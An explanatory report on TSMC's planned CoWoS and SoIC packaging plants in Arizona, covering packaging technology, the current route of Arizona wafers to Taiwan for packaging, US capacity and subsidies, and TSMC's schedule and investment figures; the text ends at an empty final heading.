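# TSMC's planned advanced packaging plants in Arizona

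## How CoWoS and SoIC packaging work

In March 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, pledged to build two advanced packaging plants in Phoenix, Arizona, where it already has a factory that makes circuits on silicon wafers. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip, and nearly every high-end AI processor needs it. At the end of 2025 TSMC still had to send wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for this step, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025), a digest of Taiwanese press reports.

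### Why an AI accelerator is several dies

A die is one piece of silicon carrying a circuit, cut from a wafer. Its size is limited by the scanner that prints circuit patterns, which exposes one rectangular field at a time through a mask called a reticle. The largest field is usually given as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, defines a reticle as slightly smaller, at 25.52 by 32.52 mm, or about 830 mm². A designer who wants more transistors than fit in that field needs a second die.

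Nvidia reached that point with its Blackwell generation of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 taken from a server. It has two processor dies, each close to the reticle limit, alongside eight stacks of memory dies known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Even if the processor fitted on one die, its memory would still require advanced packaging. The HBM comes from other companies (SK hynix, in the B200's case), so it arrives as separate silicon, and it has to sit very close to the processor. One stack of HBM4, the current generation, exchanges data over an interface 2,048 bits wide, as Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) mention in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. Twelve stacks therefore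 need more than 24,000 data connections. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit wires nearly that densely, and longer wires would also use more energy per bit.

### CoWoS step by step

CoWoS stands for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, which is the order of assembly. TSMC puts chips on a wafer of fine wiring, cuts the wafer up, and mounts each piece on a substrate, the board-like base that connects the package to the circuit board. The wiring layer is called the interposer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the process for the original version of CoWoS, which uses a silicon interposer.

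To make the interposer, TSMC etches deep holes partway through a blank wafer, lines them with insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will later carry power and signals up from below. TSMC then adds several layers of copper wiring on top, followed by tiny copper pillars with solder caps. The interposer has no transistors, but making it requires a wafer fab's tools, which is a large part of why chipmakers do this kind of packaging themselves. Contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor had to buy their silicon interposers from a foundry such as UMC, at least when Patel and his co-authors were writing.

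Every processor die and memory stack goes through electrical tests before assembly. Only those that pass, called "known good dies", continue, since one bad die can ruin the whole package. A machine called a flip-chip bonder sets each die face down on the interposer wafer, so that its contacts meet the solder-capped pillars. These joints, called microbumps, sit 30 to 60 micrometres (µm) apart. The loaded wafer passes through an oven, which melts the solder and fixes the dies in place. Resin then fills the gaps beneath the dies to protect the joints from mechanical stress, and a second bake hardens it. More resin encases the dies from above, and polishing removes the excess.

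TSMC now turns the wafer over and grinds the back until about 100 µm of interposer remains, exposing the buried ends of the copper vias. It then forms a second, coarser set of solder bumps on those ends. A saw separates the wafer into modules, another flip-chip step attaches each module to its substrate, and the finished package goes to final test. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which estimates how much packaging capacity each chip designer uses, allows about eight weeks from the start of CoWoS to a finished, tested product. A failure late in this sequence is expensive because the processor dies and HBM are already attached and must be scrapped with the interposer.

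### Three kinds of interposer

CoWoS-S is the silicon version, in volume production since 2012. Its interposers are difficult to make in large sizes. An interposer larger than one reticle can't be printed in a single exposure, so TSMC stitches together up to four neighbouring exposures. According to Hu and colleagues, as the area grows past three reticles, the extra exposures slow production, the patterns become hard to align at the seams, fewer interposers fit on each wafer, and a defect anywhere can spoil a very large piece of silicon. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives a limit of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm², and recommends the other two versions beyond it. Nvidia's older Hopper chips use CoWoS-S, and Epoch AI, in data that run to the end of 2025, assigns Google's TPU accelerators to it as well.

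In CoWoS-R, the interposer is a thin organic film with copper lines on polymer. It costs less than silicon and flexes, which helps when the package heats up and the silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts. Its wiring is coarser, with lines no narrower than 2 µm. Amazon's Trainium3 is the main current example. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes two separate CoWoS-R assemblies on one substrate, each with six layers of copper wiring, and says the two compute dies communicate through the substrate beneath them. Epoch AI classifies Trainium as CoWoS-S, but the layer-by-layer description is better evidence.

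CoWoS-L uses silicon in the interposer only where the wiring must be dense. TSMC forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer and places small, pre-tested silicon bridges among them. It fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds a wiring layer. Assembly then continues much as before. The bridges carry traffic between neighbouring dies over lines as narrow as 0.8 µm. Because each bridge is small, a manufacturing defect ruins one bridge rather than a whole interposer. Hu and colleagues built a trial package with a 43 by 58 mm interposer, more than ten bridges, three logic dies and eight HBM stacks. It survived 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 °C without a significant change in electrical resistance.

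Most of the leading accelerators have since moved to this third version. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in January 2025 that Blackwell would largely use CoWoS-L and that Nvidia would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, also uses CoWoS-L, according to Notebookcheck. Rubin was moving into mass production by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). AMD's MI455X also uses CoWoS-L. A CoWoS line in Arizona would therefore have to run the L version to be of much use to Nvidia.

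### SoIC: stacking without solder

CoWoS places dies side by side, while SoIC (System on Integrated Chips) stacks them and bonds copper directly to copper, a technique called hybrid bonding.

TSMC again starts from tested dies. It polishes the two surfaces that will meet, each an insulator dotted with copper pads, and leaves the pads a few nanometres lower than the insulator around them. When the surfaces touch, the insulators stick together through the weak attraction between molecules. Heating the stack to between 200 and 300 °C makes the copper expand until the facing pads meet. There is no solder to spread sideways, so the pads can be much closer together than bumps can.

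The spacing of the connections is measured by pitch, the distance from the centre of one pad to the centre of the next. TSMC reduced it from 9 µm in 2023 to 6 µm in 2025 and plans to reach 4.5 µm by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Density rises with the inverse square of the pitch, so a square grid of pads holds 625 per square millimetre at 40 µm, a typical pitch for solder microbumps, and about 27,800 at 6 µm. With that many connections, cache memory stacked on a processor can behave almost as if both were on one die.

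SoIC bonding is difficult because the surfaces must be extremely flat and clean. The polished surface may vary in height by only about 0.2 nanometres, and a single particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the two surfaces apart across many pads. Solder tolerates small irregularities much better because it melts. AnandTech noted that all advanced packaging needs cleanrooms and tools similar to those used to make silicon chips. SoIC is the packaging method closest to chipmaking in this respect, and TSMC classes it in its 2024 annual report as a front-end process, the industry's term for work done in the wafer fab.

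Dies can be bonded as whole wafers or one at a time. Bonding two wafers face to face is quick and precise, but both must carry dies of the same size, and some good dies inevitably end up bonded to bad ones. Placing tested dies individually avoids pairing good dies with bad ones and allows manufacturers to combine dies of different sizes and manufacturing processes. It is slower, though. A current bonder from the Dutch toolmaker Besi places around 2,000 dies an hour.

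An SoIC stack for an AI chip usually still has to be packaged with HBM, so TSMC builds the stack first and then treats it as an ordinary die in the CoWoS process. AMD's MI300X was made this way, with processor dies stacked on input-output dies and both mounted on a CoWoS silicon interposer, as TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* shows. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, the newer MI455X has eight compute dies on two larger base dies, and CoWoS-L connects them to twelve stacks of HBM4. A plant with SoIC but no CoWoS could stack the MI455X's dies but would have to send them elsewhere to be connected to the HBM. Blackwell's two processor dies sit side by side, so it depends on CoWoS rather than SoIC.

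InFO, or Integrated Fan-Out, is an older TSMC method that also connects dies through thin wiring layers but has no silicon interposer. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) classes it as "chip first", meaning TSMC embeds the dies and then builds the wiring on them, whereas CoWoS makes the interposer first and adds the dies last. A fault in InFO's wiring can therefore waste a good die already in place, which matters when the silicon is expensive. InFO is commonly used for phone processors, and it can also take an SoIC stack in place of a single die.

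### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

TSMC is planning larger CoWoS packages as designers ask for more silicon in each one. TSMC (2026) announced at its April symposium in California that it was producing 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages. A 14-reticle version, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, is due in 2028, and a larger one in 2029. Focus Taiwan reported a month later, from TSMC's event in Hsinchu, that the 2029 version would hold 24 HBM stacks.

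In 2023 another group of TSMC engineers, Hou, Lee and colleagues, warned in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* that at five to six reticles the long side of the interposer would reach 75 to 85 mm, and that mounting it on the substrate would become the bottleneck. Large modules warp, so their bumps do not all make contact at once. TSMC seems to have dealt with this at the current size of 5.5 reticles. Its head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said in August 2026 that yields on 5.5-reticle CoWoS were consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products and as high as 99% in some cases, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

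Size has another cost that good yields do nothing to remove. The industry usually states CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, and a wafer holds fewer large interposers than small ones. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 70,686 mm². At 858 mm² to the reticle, an interposer of 3.3 reticles covers 2,831 mm², and dividing one area by the other gives about 25 per wafer. An interposer of 5.5 reticles covers 4,719 mm², which gives about 15. (With TSMC's 830 mm² reticle the quotients are 25.8 and 15.5.)

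Both figures are too high, because rectangles can't completely fill a circle. If the interposers are square, lie on a regular grid, and stay 3 mm from the wafer's edge (the margin Epoch AI assumes for processor wafers), about 16 of the smaller size fit, or nine of the larger. Real interposers are not exactly square and the saw needs some room between them, so these counts are approximate, but they are closer than 25 and 15 to what a factory could fit on a wafer.

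Based on area alone, a line that handles 10,000 wafers a month could make at most about 250,000 of the smaller packages or 150,000 of the larger ones, which is 40% fewer with the same equipment. Each larger package holds more processors and memory, so total computing power would fall by less than the number of packages, and may not fall at all. Still, a capacity figure for any packaging plant, in Arizona or Taiwan, means little without the size of the packages it will make.

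The round wafer becomes a serious obstacle when interposers reach 14 reticles in size. The wafer has nearly six times the area of one such interposer, but a block of just four square ones would measure about 310 mm from corner to corner, more than the wafer's diameter. CoPoS, or Chip on Panel on Substrate, TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less area at the edges. According to press reports that TrendForce collected in December 2025, large-scale production would take place at TSMC's site in Chiayi, Taiwan, with output around the end of 2028.

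## An AI chip made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan

Nvidia's Blackwell is the best-documented example of an AI processor that begins as a wafer in Phoenix and goes to Taiwan for CoWoS.

### Blackwell's route

On 17 October 2025 Jensen Huang celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Fab 21, TSMC's factory in Phoenix (I-Connect007, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan*, 2025). The factory was still increasing its output nine months later (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). According to Taiwan's Commercial Times, TSMC made some of its first Arizona processors for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product, that same month (cited in Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). A wafer this advanced usually spends around three months in the fab.

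The finished wafers travel to Taiwan by air. The president of EVA Airways, a Taiwanese carrier, has called them a new cargo opportunity, according to TweakTown's *TSMC Arizona chips being flown back to TSMC in Taiwan*. The flight takes less than a day, but handling and customs at each end must add to that.

In Taiwan TSMC packages the dies with HBM, most of which comes from South Korea. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for CoWoS packaging and final testing, which makes this the longest stage after wafer fabrication.

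Processors meant for American-built servers then go to Texas. Foxconn has a GB300 server plant in Houston, and Wistron has one in Dallas, according to Saleem, or in neighbouring Fort Worth, according to Nvidia's blog. Wistron's plant already produces the GB300 "superchip", a board with Blackwell processors and Nvidia's Grace CPU. A Blackwell processor made in Arizona and installed in one of these servers has therefore crossed the Pacific twice.

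Nvidia had hoped to shorten this route by packaging chips in Arizona. In April 2025 it named Amkor and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, as its partners for packaging and testing there, and expected the two Texas plants to reach volume production within 12 to 15 months (Evertiq, 2025). The Texas plants have roughly kept to that schedule, but packaging in Arizona has not started.

The latest direct evidence that the chips go to Taiwan dates from July 2026, when James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported, as Saleem did, that every Blackwell die from Arizona was still packaged there. The evidence for December is indirect. President Trump broke ground on an expansion of the Phoenix site that month, and the White House listed advanced packaging among the things the completed campus will include, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground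 on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TrendForce gives 2028 for the start of production at Amkor's Arizona plant and 2029 as TSMC's target for its own. Unless a CoWoS line has opened in the meantime without being announced, the wafers are still flown to Taiwan.

Some of Fab 21's output doesn't need CoWoS. The site's customers include Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). Apple and Qualcomm are best known for phone processors, which commonly use InFO or something simpler. AMD usually mounts the dies of its server and desktop processors directly onto an ordinary substrate. These chips still need packaging, but they don't use the CoWoS lines that AI accelerators depend on.

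### Taiwan's share, and how fast it is growing

In June 2026 the New York Times published a report on packaging as a choke point for AI. In it, Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, estimated that TSMC accounted for about 95% of all advanced packaging and that its CoWoS production was about 30% short of demand. Parekh's *Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia* reproduces the passage.

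Both numbers are one analyst's estimates, and the 95% depends heavily on the definition of advanced packaging. Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor all do work that the industry calls by that name, so the figure is more plausible as a share of the packaging that AI accelerators use. There is little doubt about the shortage. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and other AI chipmakers still couldn't get enough CoWoS capacity in July, and that the excess demand was spilling over to other companies.

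TSMC plans to increase CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, and SoIC capacity by more than 90% a year, according to 赵 in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Over those five years, CoWoS capacity would grow to about 19 times its original level and SoIC capacity to about 25 times. Huang described similar growth on a January visit to Taiwan, telling reporters that advanced packaging capacity was "probably four times" what it had been less than two years earlier, KVIA reported.

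At that pace, a new American plant shrinks as a share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity during construction. A plant equal to a tenth of that capacity in one year would equal less than 6% of it the next. The shortage may also ease before any Arizona plant opens. In June 2026, Wallstreetcn, 赵's outlet, carried a report that the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from 20% to 10%, well below Jones's estimate.

TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan are in Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung, Tainan and Chiayi. Chiayi, in the south, is the main site for expansion. Qin and Yang, in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, reported in July 2026 that the first plant there had begun mass production. 赵 reports this too, but also says that equipment is still being installed in the first two plants, with stable production due in 2027. Most likely, the first plant has started production but is some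 way from full output.

Equipment suppliers expect TSMC's Chiayi site to begin with a type of packaging for Apple and to add SoIC and CoWoS later, so it will add little packaging capacity for AI chips at first. TSMC broke ground on a third plant there in June 2026, in the 90-hectare second phase. The county government expects to complete that phase's infrastructure by 2031.

### What the United States already has

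Intel is the main company doing advanced packaging in the United States. Its method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, which does roughly the same job as CoWoS-L without an interposer. Intel opened a large advanced packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024, and by July 2026 it was claiming to offer chipmaking from start to finish within the United States, as James reported. That claim is reasonable for processors that Intel makes itself. EMIB is of little use for Blackwell, because Nvidia designed that chip around CoWoS-L and would have to redesign the package. Designing a CoWoS interposer alone can take months, according to the New York Times report.

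Designers of future chips have more freedom. In July 2026, 赵's outlet relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's next TPU will use EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB with vertical connections through the bridges. That would be an important endorsement if it happens. But Intel also packages chips in Malaysia, so an order for EMIB-T doesn't guarantee work for New Mexico.

Federal support has gone mainly to wafer fabs. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, had funded 49 projects by July 2026, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Thirty-three of the projects involve making chips and nine involve assembly, testing and packaging; some involve both. Not all nine relate to AI. One of the newest is a $3 million award to Powerex, which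 packages power semiconductors in Pennsylvania.

The US government has also given up much of its control over Intel's schedule. Intel's original $7.865 billion award covered the New Mexico site as well as its fabs. In August 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the remaining milestones in exchange for a stake in the company, and GAO found that Intel no longer has to report progress on them.

The research programmes have fared worse. Congress required Commerce to set up a National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program, and in January 2025 the department awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It began reconsidering the awards that May. One recipient had received about $11.3 million by then, got nothing for the milestones it completed afterwards, and stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another recipient's award in April 2026 and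 was still undecided about the other two in July. GAO concluded that the department had no plan or timeline for meeting the law's packaging requirements, and Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to produce one.

Subramanian Iyer, a former IBM engineer, had led an effort to build a national packaging research centre with $1.1 billion in support from the Biden administration. 愛傳媒's *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026) reports that he told the New York Times that abandoning it was throwing "the baby out with the bathwater" and had left the country more dependent on TSMC. Iyer is not a neutral judge of his own programme. The centre would have trained people and tested new methods, not packaged Blackwell chips in volume, so its loss matters more for the 2030s than for the current shortage.

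Subsidies for plants may also become harder to get. Twelve companies with preliminary CHIPS agreements still had no final award in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The 35% tax credit for investment in chipmaking, which under Treasury rules includes packaging, applies only to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

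### Would packaging in Arizona be faster, cheaper or safer?

Packaging in Arizona would remove two flights and some customs work from a process that takes about 21 weeks, roughly 13 in the fab and eight in packaging and test. Saving a full week would cut delivery time by about 5%. Customers lose more time waiting for a place on a CoWoS line. A new plant in Arizona would shorten that wait, but so would the same plant in Chiayi, where TSMC has experienced staff and suppliers close by.

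The flights also cost very little per chip. TweakTown calls them an added expense and mentions rising air freight prices for AI servers, but wafers are much lighter than servers. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams. If a box of 25 weighs 10 kg with its packing and air freight costs $10 per kilogram, each wafer costs $4 to ship. A wafer holds around 60 dies of Blackwell's size, enough for 30 processors before losses, so the outward flight adds about 13 cents to each processor. Finished packages weigh more, but even at half a kilogram each, including the box, the return flight would cost $5 each.

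An advanced package may cost $500, according to Jan Vardaman of the research firm TechSearch International, whom the Times also interviewed. On these rough numbers, costs just over 1% higher than Taiwan's would cancel an Arizona plant's savings on freight. American wages and construction costs make a much larger gap likely. Tariffs could change the comparison, depending on how the US–Taiwan trade agreement treats packaged chips. Nvidia has promised Amkor a $1.5 billion prepayment to expand packaging and testing in Arizona, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). The prepayment is good evidence that Nvidia wants the capacity, but it doesn't show that Nvidia expects to save money.

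Security of supply is the better reason to build the Arizona plants. If a blockade, war or major earthquake closed Taiwan's packaging plants, Phoenix could still make AI wafers, but nobody could package them in quantity. Intel couldn't take over the work quickly, because the chips are designed for CoWoS. While this remains true, the American fabs do little to protect the supply of AI chips, however many wafers they make. TSMC and Amkor similarly presented their June 2026 packaging agreement as a way to strengthen the American supply chain, in an announcement reproduced in *TSMC and Amkor Technology Announce Long Term Partnership* (Nenni, 2026).

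An Arizona packaging plant would still give only partial protection. Most of TSMC's AI wafers come from Taiwan, and a crisis there would stop those as well, so the plant could package only about as many chips as the Arizona fabs can supply. It would also need materials and spare parts, and according to the Times passage that Parekh quotes, TSMC's key packaging suppliers are mostly in Taiwan.

### Imported memory and substrates

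Some of the most important inputs would still come from Asia. As James pointed out, nobody makes or packages HBM in the United States, and a Blackwell can't work without it. Substrates are also a bottleneck, because the Japanese company Ajinomoto holds 95% of the market for ABF, the insulating film between their wiring layers, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*. A shortage of HBM or substrates could therefore idle a CoWoS line in Phoenix even if it had plenty of local wafers.

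Packaging chips in Arizona would still require imported parts, but importing them from several countries is safer than relying on Taiwan for the whole step. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from South Korea, and ABF, the insulating film used in substrates, comes mainly from Japan, so an earthquake in Taiwan need not interrupt either supply. A war might, if it disrupted shipping across the region. Companies can prepare by stockpiling memory and substrates, but a stock of bare wafers is no help without somewhere to package them. This argument is weakest for finished substrates, because Taiwanese companies such as Unimicron make many of them.

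Some memory packaging should move to the United States. In April 2024, SK hynix announced a $3.87 billion HBM packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, with mass production targeted for the second half of 2028. If it keeps to that date, the plant will open at about the same time as Amkor's. But it will stack memory dies from South Korea, so the United States would still import the silicon.

Ending that import would require memory fabs in the United States. Micron, the largest American memory maker, has postponed opening its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its Idaho fabs are further along.

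Domestic substrates are further off. Commerce has cancelled or left in doubt three federal packaging awards, and two of them were for new kinds of substrate. Absolics's award was for a substrate with a glass core, and Applied Materials's was for one with a silicon core.

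## TSMC's own packaging plants in Phoenix

TSMC announced its two packaging plants on 4 March 2025. It said it intended to invest another $100 billion in the United States, on top of the $65 billion it was already putting into Phoenix, for a total of $165 billion (TSMC, 2025). The new money was for the packaging plants, three more wafer fabs and a research centre. TSMC gave no dates for the packaging plants and didn't say how much of the $100 billion they would cost. It said the investment would "complete the domestic AI supply chain", which overstates the case, since the memory and most of the substrates would still come from Asia.

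### The schedule so far

The earliest dates came from MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news site, which reported in July 2025 that TSMC would break ground in 2028, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground on U.S. Advanced Packaging Plants in 2028*. In August it reported an earlier schedule, with TSMC now preparing the site, starting construction in the second half of 2026 and beginning production by 2028, according to DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*. Both were press reports and did not commit TSMC to these dates.

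On 15 January 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that the company was applying for permits to build its fourth Arizona wafer fab and its first packaging plant there. He gave no opening date for the packaging plant, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). Three months later, he didn't mention the plant in his prepared remarks for TSMC's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

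The following week, at a TSMC conference in Santa Clara, California, TSMC executives said construction had begun, Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told them that TSMC would have CoWoS and 3D-IC in Arizona "before 2029" and that this was "still our goal". (3D-IC is TSMC's term for stacked chips, including SoIC.) This is the most specific date that anyone at TSMC has given in public. Construction had started about two years earlier than MoneyDJ had predicted in its first report, and a few months earlier than it had predicted in its second.

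Zhang's "before 2029" means the end of 2028 at the latest, but he was talking about building a capability. Large shipments could come later, since a plant can have working equipment for months before it ships much. Other outlets report the date more loosely. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) gives it as "by 2029", and the 2029 target that TrendForce attributes to TSMC may come from the same remark.

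TSMC hasn't improved on that date since. In October 2026 Wei gave analysts a new date for the second Arizona wafer fab but none for packaging, according to a Chinese transcript of his prepared remarks published by Wallstreetcn. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth wafer fab on 4 December, it promised packaging on the site, again without a date. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that TSMC describes its progress on the first packaging plant as early construction work, begun in 2026. Eight months after the Santa Clara conference, there is no sign yet that TSMC is installing equipment.

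### SoIC, CoWoS or both

Press reports and statements by TSMC's executives also differ on what the plants will do. This matters to Nvidia because a plant that only stacks dies couldn't package its Blackwell or Rubin chips.

MoneyDJ reported in July 2025 that the first plant, which the trade press calls AP1, would start with SoIC. The second, AP2, would use CoPoS, the panel-based successor to CoWoS, while CoWoS itself would stay in Taiwan. According to the reasoning relayed by EMSNow, SoIC was already in mass production for AMD, and TSMC expected Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom to adopt it for future high-end products. Another argument for SoIC is that it needs conditions close to those of a wafer fab, which Phoenix has.

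By August the plan for AP1 had changed to SoIC plus chip on wafer (CoW), DQIndia reported. CoW is the first part of CoWoS, ending when the dies are fixed to the interposer wafer. TSMC can outsource the remaining substrate work more easily than the interposer work. A plant with CoW would therefore do most of the difficult work on a Blackwell processor but would need a partner, such as Amkor, to finish it.

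According to Wccftech, Taiwan's Commercial Times went further and listed CoWoS, SoIC and CoW for Arizona, with completion by the end of the decade. Zhang's statement followed in April 2026.

Zhang is the best source here because he is a TSMC executive who spoke on the record after construction had begun. The two reports that left out full CoWoS came from a single outlet several months earlier. His statement may not conflict with the August report, since people in the industry often say "CoWoS" when they mean the interposer work. AP1 could do SoIC and CoW, send its modules to Amkor for mounting, and still fit his description. TSMC hasn't said whether it will do the substrate step in its own plant.

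TSMC also hasn't said which version of CoWoS it will install. Nvidia's needs suggest CoWoS-L, but this is an inference.

AMD seems likely to be an early user. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the December groundbreaking that AMD looked forward to being among the first to use TSMC's newest American technologies, including advanced packaging, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Like Nvidia, AMD would need CoWoS there, and it would also need SoIC for the MI455X.

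### The second plant, and how much either could make

AP2 is much less certain. The permits Wei mentioned in January were only for the first packaging plant, and TSMC has published no construction or opening date for AP2. MoneyDJ reported in July 2025 that AP2 was intended to serve demand after 2030.

That timing fits what TSMC has said about CoPoS. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that the company was still developing it, partly to control the cost of very large packages. Chiayi is not due to start mass production of CoPoS until late 2028 at the earliest, and TSMC is unlikely to start the process in Phoenix before it works in Chiayi. TSMC treats new generations of transistors the same way. Wei said on the company's April call that it reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because production has to stay close to research. If AP2 is a CoPoS plant, it would not start production until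 the 2030s. TSMC could instead use the building for CoWoS, and it would have good reason to, because customers are still short of CoWoS capacity.

TSMC has published no capacity figure for either plant, in wafers or in finished packages. About 30% of its wafer capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are finished, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), but nobody has given an equivalent figure for packaging.

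By a rough estimate, packaging 5,000 Blackwell wafers a month in Phoenix would take a CoWoS line of more than 9,000 wafers a month. A wafer of Blackwell dies makes about 30 processors before losses. If each processor sits on an interposer of about 3.3 reticles, 16 interposers fit on a wafer, so each wafer of processors needs nearly two wafers of interposers. If the plant were small, TSMC would still fly many Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

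In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and expected to spend 10% to 20% of it on advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That is $6 billion to $12.8 billion worldwide. TSMC doesn't report how much of this goes to packaging, either worldwide or in Phoenix, so the total gives only a loose upper limit on the year's packaging spending in Phoenix.

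### From $165 billion to $265 billion

TSMC expanded its Arizona plan twice in 2026, first adding land and then money. In January, Wei said the company had just bought a second large piece of land nearby. The purchase nearly doubled the space for plants, from 1,100 acres to 2,000 across the two campuses.

The same month, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade and investment agreement. It provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies, in semiconductors and other industries, and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to America, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*. Under the terms Commerce set out in January, a Taiwanese company building chip capacity in the United States can, during construction, import up to 2.5 times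 the planned capacity without paying the special semiconductor tariffs, and up to 1.5 times once it has finished building. This gives TSMC a reason to start plants early and plan large ones, though it is less clear how far a packaging plant would count towards the allowance.

Taiwan's government also has a say because it reviews large overseas investments. It has approved a $20 billion capital injection for the Arizona project, less than 8% of what TSMC now plans to spend there.

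TSMC announced that larger total on 16 July 2026, adding $100 billion to reach $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce attributed the increase to the trade agreement, while Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. Both probably played a part, but demand must explain a good deal of the increase, because TSMC also raised its worldwide capital budget that day, which no agreement with Washington required.

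It is unclear how many packaging plants the $265 billion will pay for. The Commerce Department counts 12 facilities: the six wafer fabs and two packaging plants already planned, plus four new ones. The Arizona Commerce Authority treats all four new ones as wafer fabs, which gives ten fabs and two packaging plants. But Wei told analysts that the new money would pay for wafer fabs "as well as advanced packaging fabs". When one of them asked how many plants this meant, he said probably four or more, and agreed that this number included both wafer fabs and packaging plants.

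By TSMC's account, which should take precedence over the state's, Arizona will have more than two packaging plants. If two of the four new facilities are for packaging, for example, the final campus would have eight wafer fabs and four packaging plants. TSMC has not published how many of the four will be for packaging, and its page on the Arizona project still lists two packaging plants, followed by an unspecified number of additional ones.

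There is no timetable for the additions. When asked for one in July, Wei said the schedule would "depend on the market situation". In October he told analysts that TSMC would build 13 wafer fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six overseas, according to Wallstreetcn. If the overseas count includes TSMC's current construction projects in Japan and Germany, it can include few of the four extra Arizona plants.

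### The December groundbreaking and Texas

President Trump attended the ceremony on 4 December 2026 and put TSMC's investment at $365 billion. GeekRadar reported that TSMC then told Reuters the official figure was still $265 billion, including the $100 billion it added in July.

Trump may not have been the only one to confuse the figures. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that Wei himself announced a further $100 billion at the ceremony, but notes that TSMC still used $265 billion in its formal statements. The White House repeated the higher number in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes. The $265 billion figure is safer because TSMC is spending the money and declined to confirm $365 billion when it had the chance. Even if the extra $100 billion is real, nobody has connected it to a packaging plant.

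Some of TSMC's future American investment may go to Texas. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was looking beyond Arizona and had sent a team to evaluate sites in Texas. He also described talks about using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC would operate any plant involved. By December there was a proposal for a TSMC plant in Texas, a separate project that needs its own approvals. TSMC has not announced any packaging for it. A Texas wafer fab without packaging would increase the number of American wafers that have to be shipped to Phoenix or Taiwan.

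### What could delay the plants

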